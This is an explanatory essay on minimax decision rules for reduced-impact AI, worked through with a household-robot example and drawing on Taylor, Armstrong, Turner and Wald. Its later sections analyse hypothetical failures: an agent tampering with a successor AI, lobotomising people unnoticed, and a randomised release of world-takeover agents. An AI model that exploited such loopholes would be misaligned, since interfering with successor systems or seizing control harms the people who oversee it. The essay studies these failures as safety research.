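# Learning the Utility Function While Keeping a Safety Guarantee

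## Utility functions, evidence and kinds of guarantee

A designer can restrict an artificial agent to actions that make nothing worse according to any utility function that might be correct. Can the agent still learn which utility function is correct under that restriction?

The question comes from *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a forum post that grew out of a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. The worry is that people write down objectives badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Her test terrain contains no lava, so when the robot later meets lava, the reward function returns an arbitrary number for it and the robot may drive straight in. A better robot would consider several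 possible objectives, including some that penalise lava, and would treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wanted. An agent's candidate set, written V, is the set of utility functions it treats as possibly correct.

### Utilities, policies and scales

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, or the probability of each action it might take there. One policy can therefore include both "if the owner objects, stop" and "if she does not, carry on", so a plan for learning is itself a policy.

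A household robot might find a pile of papers in its owner's study and have two candidate utility functions: "clear", in which the owner wants the room free of paper, and "keep", in which she still needs the papers.

| Action | Utility if "clear" is correct | Utility if "keep" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 12 | −20 |
| Put them in a box | 3 | 3 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 |

Preferences do not fully determine these numbers. If someone's preferences obey the standard axioms, the utility function that represents them is, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), "unique up to positive affine transformation". This means we can multiply the function by any positive constant and add any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it will still represent the same preferences. This freedom is harmless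 when there is only one utility function, because the same action is best under every version.

With two candidate utility functions, the choice of unit can change the robot's decision. If the robot gives "clear" a probability of 0.75 and maximizes the weighted average, throwing the papers out scores 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 20 = 4 and the box scores 3, so it throws them out. Doubling every number in the "keep" column doesn't change what the owner prefers, but throwing out then scores −1 and the box 3.75, so the robot chooses the box. An agent that judges each action by its lowest score is also sensitive to the zero point. In the original table it chooses the box, whose lowest score is 3. Adding 25 to the whole "keep" column changes the lowest scores to 5 for throwing out, 3 for the box and 0 for leaving, so it throws the papers out.

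The zero of a utility function can't be learned from people's choices, because they would make the same choices wherever it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method, showing that shifting the features of the training environment by a constant doesn't change what the robot infers about the reward. So the designer has to choose a zero point and a unit. In the table, zero is the status quo, meaning what would happen if the robot shut down immediately.

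### Learning values from evidence

In value learning, the agent infers which candidate is correct from what it observes. The Bayesian form of this inference starts from a prior, the probability that the agent gives each candidate beforehand. It adds a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if a given candidate were the correct one. Multiplying the two for each candidate, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, yields the posterior, the agent's new probabilities:

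$$P(v \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid v)\,P(v)}{\sum_{v' \in V} P(e \mid v')\,P(v')}$$

Suppose the robot waits for an afternoon to see whether the owner takes a sheet from the pile to read, and that she does so with probability 0.1 if "clear" is correct and 0.9 if "keep" is. If she reads one, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for "clear" and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for "keep". Dividing each by their sum, 0.3, gives posteriors of 0.25 for "clear" and 0.75 for "keep", the reverse of the priors. If she ignores the pile, the products are 0.675 and 0.025, and the robot ends up about 96 per cent sure of "clear".

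The likelihoods usually come from a model of how people behave. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir use an expert's actions as evidence. They assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward the expert could still collect after taking it, multiplied by a number representing confidence in the expert's skill. Researchers use the same scheme to describe how people infer one another's motives. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a model observer starts with a prior about the population's self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and revises it for one individual as that person makes choices.

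In Alice's case, the evidence is the reward function she wrote, and its likelihood depends on how well it would have made the robot behave in her test terrain. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot cannot infer from her choice which she meant. Evidence that is equally probable under every candidate does not change the prior. The same happens when facts that the agent already takes as given screen off later evidence, making it equally probable under every candidate.

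This method has two weaknesses that affect any guarantee relying on it, both raised by the AI researcher Rohin Shah in a comment under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. It is hard to draw up a set of candidate utility functions that is sure to include the true one, and the designer must assume a likelihood that no fact about the world can show to be right. A guarantee that no candidate will lose does not help a person whose utility function is missing from the set.

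### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

Michael Cohen argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the post on which Shah was commenting, that a Bayesian agent unsure of its utility function won't necessarily act cautiously until it knows more. If the agent expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it acts as though the weighted average of the candidate utility functions were its own, however unsure it is.

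For example, if the robot cannot watch its owner, it compares averages of 4, 3 and 0 and throws the papers out, accepting a one-in-four chance of a loss of 20. A second robot, certain of a single utility function with the scores 4, 3 and 0, would do the same. Ramachandran and Amir prove the general result for sequential decisions. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value over a distribution of reward functions equals its value under their mean. The best policy for the distribution is therefore the best policy for the mean reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat this as well known and note that it assumes the agent can learn nothing more about its reward.

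If the robot can wait for the afternoon, it can then box the papers if she has read one and throw them out otherwise. With probability 0.3 she reads a sheet, and boxing the papers yields a utility of 3. With probability 0.7 she does not, and throwing them out has an expected utility of about 10.9 under the revised beliefs. This policy has an expected utility of 8.5, against 4 for acting at once, so the robot waits. It would still prefer to wait unless the delay reduced expected utility by more than 4.5. This is an instance of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Neth restates it in *Rational Aversion to Information* as the claim that an agent that maximises expected utility should always accept free, relevant information. Neth adds that Good's argument depends on the agent being certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and that without this certainty, rationality can require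 it to refuse such information.

Cohen proposes looking at expected information gain where others have looked at uncertainty. He measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the candidates are equally probable and zero when one of them is certain. The robot's entropy is 0.81 bits whether or not it can watch the owner. Expected information gain is the average distance between the agent's later beliefs and its present ones (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later from the present). For the robot, this is 0.41 bits if it can watch the owner and zero if it cannot, and it holds back only if it can watch.

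This kind of caution is temporary. Cohen cited a theorem that the information an agent expects to gain while following its own policy tends to zero, and he said it does so "pretty fast". Shah objected that a limit theorem does not establish a speed. Cohen answered that he believed the sum of the expected gains over all time was finite, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t. (A finite sum guarantees that rate only if the gains fall steadily, so the speed remains somewhat uncertain.) Cohen added that the agent must already have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time the evidence runs out, because from then on it simply pursues its best guess.

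A Bayesian agent can still be cautious. If the loss from discarding the papers were 100 units instead of 20, the average for throwing them out would be −16, and the robot would choose the box even with no prospect of learning. This caution depends on the prior, though. At the original stakes, a robot that gave "keep" a probability of 1 per cent would score throwing out at about 11.7 and would not wait for permission. Designers who want more caution than the average provides have to build it in separately. In *Inverse Reward Design*, for instance, the robot first infers a distribution over rewards and then plans with an explicit aversion to risk.

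### Knightian uncertainty and the minimax rule

A more drastic remedy is to drop the prior. Uncertainty without assigned probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The standard illustration is an urn of 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

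A person who judges each bet by its worst expected result has exactly these preferences. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black could have no chance at all. A bet on "black or yellow" has a fixed two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" may have only a one-third chance. This is the minimax rule, which chooses the policy whose worst expected utility is highest. Many writers call it maximin. The two names are equivalent because, as IEEE's *Minimax techniques* explains, minimising the largest loss amounts to maximising the smallest gain.

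*Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* applies the rule with the utility function itself as the unknown:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{v \in V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,v(X) \mid O;\, \pi\,\right]$$

Here π is a policy from the set Π of available policies, v is a candidate utility function, and X is the outcome. O is the fixed information, meaning the facts about our world that the agent takes as given whenever it computes an expected utility. For each policy, the agent computes the expected utility under every candidate and keeps the lowest value. It then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. This rule doesn't use the probability that any candidate is correct.

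Under this rule, the robot boxes the papers, even if the designer is 99 per cent sure of "clear". If "clear" is correct, the owner gets 9 fewer units of utility than she would have under a less cautious rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the rule appears too pessimistic, and describes variants that mix the worst expected utility with the best. The rule also breaks the independence axiom of standard decision theory, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never reverse a preference between them.

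### Three guarantees

"No candidate loses" can mean several things when a policy depends on evidence. The robot's waiting policy illustrates the differences. If "clear" is correct, the owner reads a sheet with probability 0.1, and the policy's expected utility is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.1. If "keep" is correct, the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7. Both values are positive, and neither depends on the prior.

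| Guarantee | Requirement | The waiting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | No candidate loses in expectation, given everything in O | Fails if O includes the fact that the owner ignored the pile: throwing out then scores −20 on "keep" |
| Advance | No candidate loses in expectation, averaged over all the evidence that the agent might have seen | Holds, with 11.1 on "clear" and 0.7 on "keep" |
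| High-probability | The correct utility function does not lose, except with a stated small probability | Holds with a failure probability of 10 per cent: an owner who needs her papers ignores them one afternoon in ten |

A policy that meets the conditional guarantee whatever the evidence turns out to be also meets the advance guarantee, because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. But a policy can meet the advance guarantee without meeting the conditional one. For an owner who needs her papers, the waiting policy is good on average over all her possible afternoons, but bad on an afternoon when she happens not to touch them. The high-probability guarantee does not limit the size of the rare loss. It would hold at the same 10 per cent if the papers were worth 20,000 units to her.

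The forum post requires the conditional guarantee, meaning that switching on a minimax agent must be good given what people already know about the world. A favourable average that includes worlds they know they do not live in is not enough.

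## A rule under which no candidate loses

The forum post's first rule meets the conditional guarantee by giving every candidate the same zero point. The post appears on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, under the username jessicata and dated 2 April 2015. The account belongs to Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

For each candidate, the designer takes any function w that represents its preferences, works out its expected value if the agent shuts down at once, and subtracts that number:

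$$v(X) = w(X) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(X) \mid O;\, \text{shutdown}\,\right]$$

Now E[v(X) | O; shutdown] = 0 for every v in V. The agent applies the minimax rule to the shifted functions and chooses a policy π*.

### Proof of the guarantee

Shutting down is one of the policies in Π, and its lowest score is zero because all its scores are zero. The agent picks the policy with the highest lowest score, so the lowest score of π* is at least zero. For every candidate v, therefore:

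$$\mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi^*] \;\ge\; \min_{v' \in V} \mathbb{E}[v'(X) \mid O; \pi^*] \;\ge\; \min_{v' \in V} \mathbb{E}[v'(X) \mid O; \text{shutdown}] = 0$$

Adding back the constant gives the same result in the original units: no w has a lower expected value under π* than under shutdown.

The proof uses no prior and no common unit, and it doesn't require the best policy. An agent with little time to search could take the first policy it finds whose lowest score is zero or more, and shut down if it finds none.

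The rule needs correct expected utilities, and the hardest one to get right is the baseline. The baseline is the status quo, meaning what people would do without the agent, which may include building other AI systems. Taylor points out that its value depends on facts such as the probability that people will create a friendly AI. A perfect reasoner could work this out from what it already knows, but it is unclear what happens with an imperfect one. Suppose shutting down is worth 10 units under some candidate utility function, but the agent estimates 6. If a policy would yield 8, the agent would calculate a gain of 2 when the policy actually causes a loss of 2.

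The guarantee also covers only averages. A policy that gives some candidate a 90% chance of gaining 2 units and a 10% chance of losing 15 still passes, because the candidate gains 0.3 units on average.

### Why the agent must know which world it is in

The formula includes O to stop the agent from sacrificing a candidate in our world for a gain in some other world.

Suppose that the robot's calculations cover two houses, each with probability one half. In one, the papers are in the study, and the utilities are those of the earlier table. In the other, someone has put the papers out for recycling, and the robot could carry them back indoors, which would score −4 on "clear" and 28 on "keep". One plan is to throw the papers out if they are in the study and bring them back if they are on the kerb. It scores 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 on "clear" and −0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 28 = 4 on "keep". A gentler plan,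 boxing the papers in the study and leaving those on the kerb alone, scores only 1.5 on each. The robot therefore adopts the first plan, finds the papers in the study and throws them out. An owner who needed them loses 20 units, while the 28 units that offset this loss in the calculation come only from the other house, which may not exist.

The robot could see which house it was in when it acted, but it had chosen its plan by averaging over both houses. Taylor calls this deciding from "behind the veil", meaning without knowing which world is real. If the designer puts "the papers are in the study" into O, the other house drops out of the average. The score for throwing out is then −20 on "keep", so the robot reaches for the box.

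A single missing fact can cause a similar problem. Suppose either kind of owner would be glad to lose duplicates, with a utility of 12 on "clear" and 5 on "keep", and O makes it 95 per cent probable that the papers are duplicates. Throwing them out then scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 on "keep", which beats the 3 for the box. But the owner may know that these are the only copies, in which case the guarantee still holds given O but is no use to her.

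Taylor therefore wants O to hold all the information that people have, and she finds this worrying. Nobody can write down everything they remember. And if it is dangerous to give the agent too few facts, it may be just as dangerous to give it all the facts and a poor method of inference. (The same demand for a full O is what causes trouble for the version of the rule that learns.)

### Bewley's inertia rule

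Economists have a similar rule for a different unknown. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory, which dates from 1986, a decision maker knows her utility function u but not the probabilities. Echenique, Pomatto and Vinson (2021), in *Twofold Conservatism in Choice under Uncertainty*, state his criterion. If C is the set of probability distributions that she takes seriously, she leaves the status quo g for an alternative f only if

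$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for all } p \in C$$

Suppose a bet pays 10 if it rains and loses 6 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.7 has an expected gain between −1.2 and 5.2, and she declines because the lowest value is negative. If she could narrow the probability range to between 0.4 and 0.6, her lowest expected gain would be 0.4 and she would accept.

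*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, a 2000 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains why the status quo should have this privilege. Bewley had dropped the axiom of completeness, under which a person can rank any two options. Without that axiom, she could make a series of inconsistent choices. Bewley's inertia assumption, that she stays with the status quo unless something is clearly better, prevents this.

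Replacing the set of probability distributions in Bewley's test with a set of utility functions gives a rule very close to Taylor's. But Bewley's assumption doesn't determine which alternative to choose when several beat the status quo. The Reserve Bank paper mentions picking some midpoint as one possibility. Taylor's formula selects the alternative with the highest minimum. In effect, it combines Bewley's test with the minimax rule, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms in 1989.

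Echenique and colleagues examine a stricter test, in which the alternative's worst expected result must exceed the status quo's best. Suppose the status quo is worth 2 under one theory and 8 under another, and an alternative is worth 5 and 9. Bewley's decision maker switches, because the alternative is better under both theories. A "twofold conservative" decision maker keeps the status quo, because 5 is less than 8. For Taylor's agent the two tests are equivalent, because every shifted candidate scores the status quo at exactly zero, which makes its best and worst scores the same.

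Another result from *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* that carries over is that a mixture of two gambles can beat the status quo when neither gamble does so alone. Suppose one action scores 10 on "clear" and −4 on "keep", and another scores −4 on "clear" and 10 on "keep". The agent may not choose either action directly, but it may toss a coin between them, since that scores an expected 3 on each candidate. Once the coin has landed, one candidate faces an expected loss of 4. The guarantee still holds formally, because the result of the toss was not in O.

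### Armstrong's satisficer

*Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015), published three weeks before Taylor's post, describes a design that Taylor calls similar to her own. A satisficer is an agent that aims for a good enough result rather than the best possible one. Armstrong wanted a satisficer for a goal u that would give little help to an agent maximising u and little resistance to an agent minimising u.

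His design uses two other agents with opposed aims. The designer wants u to be high and some other quantity v to be low. It does not know what u and v are, only that u can easily come close to its upper limit. All it can do is draw up plans for the satisficer. The verifier wants v to be high and cares very slightly about u. It is a hypothetical agent that people would release later, and it decides only whether the satisficer gets built.

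The designer would not propose a satisficer that raised v, and the verifier would veto one that lowered it. A satisficer that gets past both should bring u near its limit and leave v roughly unchanged. Since the designer doesn't know v, its satisficer has to leave nearly everything unchanged, which Armstrong interprets as a general requirement of low impact.

Taylor's rule is more permissive. If a plan would add 3 units to every candidate, her agent welcomes it, whereas the satisficer's designer would object to the rise in v. On the other hand, the satisficer has a job to do, and the basic minimax agent has none beyond raising the lowest score. (Taylor's post adds a main goal in a later formula.)

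In the comments, Taylor suggested a simpler arrangement: let an agent that knows u design the satisficer, pick v at random, and give a veto to an agent that favours v, one that opposes it, or both. Armstrong thought that two vetoes would resemble a single veto held by a "resource gathering agent", which is equally likely to want v or its opposite. Taylor disagreed. If the satisficer raised v by one unit and changed nothing else, the agent opposed to v would veto it, but the resource gatherer would be indifferent because its possible gain and loss would average to zero. Armstrong's point was that a resource gatherer still minds losing money and power, because it will want them whichever goal it turns out to have. Both are right, because vetoes from opposed agents protect the level of v, while a resource gatherer's veto protects the means of changing it.

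### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation also protects the means of achieving goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. Turner's method rewards the agent for its assigned task and subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could carry out a range of auxiliary tasks. If one of those tasks involves picking up small objects from the floor, the kick makes it harder, so the penalty applies even though no one mentioned credit cards.

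The auxiliary tasks need not resemble what people want. Turner hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. The method relies on a correlation between goals rather than on the contents of V, as minimax does, so it could help when no one can write down the correct goal.

Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in what the agent could do. Alignment Forum's *Impact Regularization* describes the hope behind such methods, which is that an agent penalised for gaining or losing control over the future won't take control away from people. Suppose the household robot could acquire a fleet of machines that would let it clear or restore any room in town, at no expected loss to any candidate. The minimax agent would have no reason to avoid this, but attainable utility preservation would penalise the increase in what the robot could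 do.

The method has no theorem like the one above. A large enough reward for the task can outweigh the penalty. The support for the method is experimental. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), it equalled or beat relative reachability, the leading impact measure at the time, on a set of benchmark tasks. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner does not claim to have an approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

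### When the rule permits only inaction

An agent can satisfy Taylor's guarantee by doing nothing, and for some candidate sets it can do little else. Suppose V contains both v and −v. A safe policy needs E[v] ≥ 0 and −E[v] ≥ 0, so E[v] must be zero. No policy can then have a lowest score above zero, so shutdown ties for best. Taylor accepts that such an agent may be unable to do anything except shut down, since it at least lowers no candidate's expected utility.

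The rule can prevent any expected gain even when no two candidates are exact opposites. Suppose three candidates each favour a different one of three heirs to a fixed estate, and each measures utility as the money its heir receives beyond the status quo. The three utilities always add up to zero, so no heir can gain unless another loses, and the agent has to leave each heir's expected share unchanged.

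A general condition covers both cases. If V is finite and the agent can choose at random among a finite number of policies, John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{v \in V}\, \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi] \;=\; \min_{p}\,\max_{\pi}\, \sum_{v \in V} p(v)\, \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi]$$

where p ranges over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the candidates. The left side is zero exactly when there is some p under which no policy beats shutdown. With v and −v, that p gives each a probability of one half. So a minimax agent can improve every candidate's position only if every possible prior over V would favour some policy over shutting down. A Bayesian agent needs only its own prior to do so.

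This makes a wide V a problem. A designer who is afraid of leaving something out might include every utility function that a short computer program can express. Putting a minus sign in front of a program hardly lengthens it, so V would also contain the negation of nearly every v, and the agent would do nothing.

### Scale, and candidates that are hard to improve

Fixing the zero point leaves the unit open. If the designer multiplies one candidate by a positive constant, all its expected utilities keep their signs. Policies that were safe remain safe and unsafe ones remain unsafe. The choice among the safe ones can change, though, as it does here if the robot can also file the originals and shred the copies:

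| Action | "Clear" | "Keep" | "Keep" multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 12 | −20 | −80 |
| Put them in a box | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| File originals, shred copies | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original "keep" column, the lowest scores are 3 for the box and 2 for filing, so the robot uses the box. With the multiplied column, the lowest scores are 3 for the box and 8 for filing, so it files the papers. It doesn't throw them out on either scale. A designer who picks the units badly gets a less useful agent but keeps all of the protection.

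A commenter under the minimax post raised a related worry that if one utility function gave scores far below the others, the agent would spend all its attention and resources on that one. The reply was that this can't quite happen when every candidate scores zero on the status quo, but that some candidates may be much harder than others to raise above zero, and the agent will spend more effort on those. Suppose the agent has ten hours, and an hour's work adds 4 units on an easy candidate or 0.1 on a hard one. To maximize the lowest score, the agent keeps the two scores equal by spending about nine and three quarter hours on the hard candidate. Each candidate then gains just under 1 unit, whereas spending all ten hours on the easy candidate would have raised its score by 40.

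The commenter proposed a way of combining the candidates that starts out closer to a sum and approaches the minimum as the agent's resources grow. The thread also contains the suggestion of a "soft minimum", which Armstrong had considered for his satisficer. A common version for n candidates is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in V} e^{-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi]}\right)$$

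For small β this is close to the plain average, and for large β it is close to the minimum. The guarantee is weaker, because a candidate can now lose, but by no more than (ln n)/β. Shutdown scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. The exponentials then add up to at most n, so each one is at most n, which gives the bound. With β = 1, the limit is 0.69 units for two candidates and 6.9 for a thousand. The designer has to decide how much potential loss to accept in exchange for a more useful agent.

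### Wrong candidates and missing ones

The same commenter also objected that if one candidate in V is a mistake, and the agent predicts that people will notice and build a new AI without it, the agent might try to prevent that AI or alter it to serve the mistaken candidate too. The reply was that the baseline is the status quo, which already includes people designing their later AI. The minimax agent will therefore do nothing that leaves the later AI's values worse off than they would normally be, unless those values are missing from V.

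The rule limits the total harm to the later AI's values but doesn't forbid the agent from interfering with that AI. Suppose the agent's other work adds 6 units to those values and nothing to the mistaken candidate, so the agent's lowest score is 0. Tampering with the later AI would lower the first score by 4 and raise the second by 2. Both scores would then be 2, which is a higher minimum, so under the rule the agent tampers. People end up better off than if they had never switched the agent on, but with an AI they didn't intend.

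Taylor had raised the problem of missing values in a comment on Armstrong's post, warning that if no v is close to human values, an agent might destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong replied that destroying human values on a large scale means destroying or neutralising humans, which would be hard to do without making it easier or harder for a future agent to pursue some unknown v.

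Taylor answered that if none of the candidates is written in concepts that refer to anything mental, the agent could lobotomise everyone and no candidate's score would reflect it. Armstrong said that his design was meant to avoid this problem. A later agent would find v much easier to maximise without human opposition, so lobotomising everyone would count as a large impact even if no one had defined a lobotomy. Taylor agreed that this made sense. But the defence depends on the verifier in the satisficer design, which expects to act in the world later and takes into account how hard that will be. The candidates in Taylor's rule score only outcomes, so her agent lacks this defence.

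She then described a way around the satisficer too, similar to the earlier coin toss between two forbidden actions. Suppose that the expected value of some v is 20 by default, and that it would be 100 if an agent pursuing v took over the world and −100 if an agent opposing v did. Releasing the supporter with probability 0.6 and the opponent with probability 0.4 keeps the expected value at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Taylor argued that the designer could build such a lottery over nearly all v at once, adjusting the probabilities so that almost every expected value stayed the same. Some agent would then certainly take over the world, very probably with a goal far from human values.

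Taylor saw some hope that the set would include human values. They might be simple to describe given what an AI observes, and a prior that favours simplicity would then give them a non-negligible probability. Her last suggestion in the exchange was to draw the candidates from the goals that a future singleton (a single agent in control of the world) might have, and to trust that human values are probable enough among them.

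## How a minimax agent learns without a prior

Under Taylor's first rule, the household robot can't learn whether "clear" or "keep" is correct by watching its owner, because it forecasts the same afternoon for her in either case. With the earlier priors, it expects her to read a sheet with probability 0.3. Boxing the papers if she reads one and throwing them out otherwise then scores 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 20 = −13.1 on "keep". But an owner who needs her papers would read one with a probability much higher than 0.3.

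Taylor's second rule scores each candidate in the world that the agent expects if that candidate is correct:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{v \in V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,v(X) \mid O;\, \pi, v\,\right]$$

The candidate v now appears twice, first to score the outcome and then to determine how probable each observation and outcome is. With this change, the same policy again scores 0.7 for "keep".

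The zero point needs the same correction, because what happens after a shutdown may also depend on what people want. For each candidate, the designer subtracts the value of shutting down in the world where that candidate is correct. Shutdown then scores zero on every candidate, and the earlier proof still works. If the correct utility function is in V, the agent scores at least as well on it as shutdown would, averaged over whatever evidence O leaves open.

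### Likelihoods and minimax estimation

To apply this rule, the agent needs likelihoods, such as the 0.1 and 0.9 for the owner's reading. As under the first rule, it needs no prior, because it never averages over the candidates.

Statisticians choose estimators in the same way. A statistician who doesn't know the true value of some quantity picks a procedure that specifies what to conclude from each possible set of data. For every possible true value, she calculates the procedure's average loss, called its risk. A minimax procedure has the lowest possible maximum risk. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald considered a minimax procedure a reasonable solution when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. In Taylor's rule, the candidate corresponds to the unknown true value, the policy to the procedure, and low expected utility to high risk.

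Taylor suggests that the likelihoods themselves could be subject to Knightian uncertainty. The agent would then take the lowest score over every candidate and every likelihood it considers possible.

### An observation that is right three times in four

Taylor's example has two candidates, v₁ and v₂, and nothing in O. The agent will see either o₁ or o₂. If v₁ is correct it sees o₁ with probability 0.75, and if v₂ is correct it sees o₂ with probability 0.75. It then chooses one of three outcomes:

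| Outcome | Utility if v₁ is correct | Utility if v₂ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃, a compromise | 3 | 3 |

Without an observation, the agent would choose the compromise. With one, it has nine policies that involve no randomness, since it can pair any of three outcomes with each observation. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Policy | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ | Lowest | Average |
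|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ after o₁, x₂ after o₂ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Always x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ after o₁, x₃ after o₂ | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.375 |
| Always x₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| x₂ after o₁, x₁ after o₂ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Following the observation scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on each candidate, which beats the compromise. No other policy has a better worst case. A policy's lowest score can't exceed its average over the two candidates, and none of the nine policies averages more than 3.75, so no random mixture of them does either.

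If the observation is right with probability a, following it scores 5a on each candidate. This beats the compromise, which scores 3, when a is above 60 per cent. An observation that is right less than 40 per cent of the time is also useful, because the agent can do the opposite. Between 40 and 60 per cent, the agent compromises.

The break-even accuracy depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong choice pays w instead of 0, following the observation scores 5a + w(1 − a), and the break-even point is (3 − w)/(5 − w). For w = −5 this is 80 per cent, and for w = −20 it is 92 per cent. If the agent knows only that the accuracy lies between 65 and 85 per cent, it uses the lower figure. In the original example, 65 per cent accuracy gives a score of 3.25, so the agent still follows the observation. With a range from 55 to 95 per cent, it would compromise.

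If each observation is independently right 55 per cent of the time, a single one isn't worth following, but three together can be. The agent can choose x₁ if all three point to v₁, x₂ if all three point to v₂, and the compromise otherwise. If v₁ is correct, all three point to v₁ with probability 0.166 and to v₂ with probability 0.091, so this policy scores about 3.06 on v₁. By symmetry, it scores the same on v₂.

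### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian agent might ignore the same observation. Suppose it gives v₁ a prior probability of 0.9. After seeing o₂, it still gives v₁ a probability of 0.75, so x₁ has an expected utility of 3.75 and the compromise only 3. It therefore chooses x₁ whatever it sees, and scores 0 if v₂ is correct. But a Bayesian agent that starts at 50/50 follows the observation, just as the minimax agent does.

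Wald's minimax theorem explains why the two agree. It extends the result by von Neumann that gave the condition for inaction under the first rule. Applied to the second rule, it gives

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{v \in V}\, \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi, v] \;=\; \min_{p}\,\max_{\pi}\, \sum_{v \in V} p(v)\, \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi, v]$$

where p ranges over the possible priors. A prior that achieves the minimum on the right is called least favourable, because a Bayesian who holds it has the lowest expected utility even when acting optimally. A minimax policy is optimal for a Bayesian with that prior.

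Wald described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the truth and the experimenter picks a procedure. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures*, Nature chooses a prior first, knowing that the statistician will see it and respond as well as possible. Nature's best choice is the least favourable prior. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the risk, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable for an experimenter who doesn't know Nature's choice to act as if Nature did.

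In Taylor's example, 50/50 is a least favourable prior, though not the only one. For any prior on v₁ between one third and two thirds, a Bayesian should follow the observation and expects 3.75 from doing so. Outside that range, a Bayesian can expect more. Symmetry gives a quick way to find the 50/50 prior. If swapping the two hypotheses leaves the problem unchanged, the mirror image of a least favourable prior is also least favourable, and so is the average of the two, which is 50/50. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses this method on a different problem.

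Another shortcut is to find a policy that is optimal for some prior and scores the same on every candidate. Such a policy is minimax, and the prior is least favourable. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses this to estimate how common a gene variant is, by adjusting the prior until the estimator's risk no longer depends on the true frequency.

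The least favourable prior depends on the payoffs, so it is not an opinion about which candidate is correct. Suppose x₂ pays 10 instead of 5 when v₂ is correct. An agent that follows the observation now scores 3.75 on v₁ and 7.5 on v₂. It can raise the lower score by choosing x₁ with probability 3/7 when it sees o₂, which brings both scores to about 4.29. The least favourable prior now puts probability 6/7 on v₁, though the evidence for v₁ is no stronger than before.

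### Conditions for the theorem

In *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) state the basic minimax theorem, which holds if the set of possible truths is finite and the statistician may randomise. For Taylor's rule, these conditions are a finite V and an agent that can mix policies.

Mixing matters even without the observation and the compromise, when the agent has only x₁ and x₂ to choose from. Either choice has a lowest score of 0, while a coin toss between them has an expected score of 2.5 on each candidate. A Bayesian at 50/50 also expects 2.5, so the two sides of the equation are equal only if the agent may toss the coin. Always choosing x₁ is also optimal for the Bayesian, but it scores 0 on v₂, so a policy that is optimal for the least favourable prior isn't necessarily minimax.

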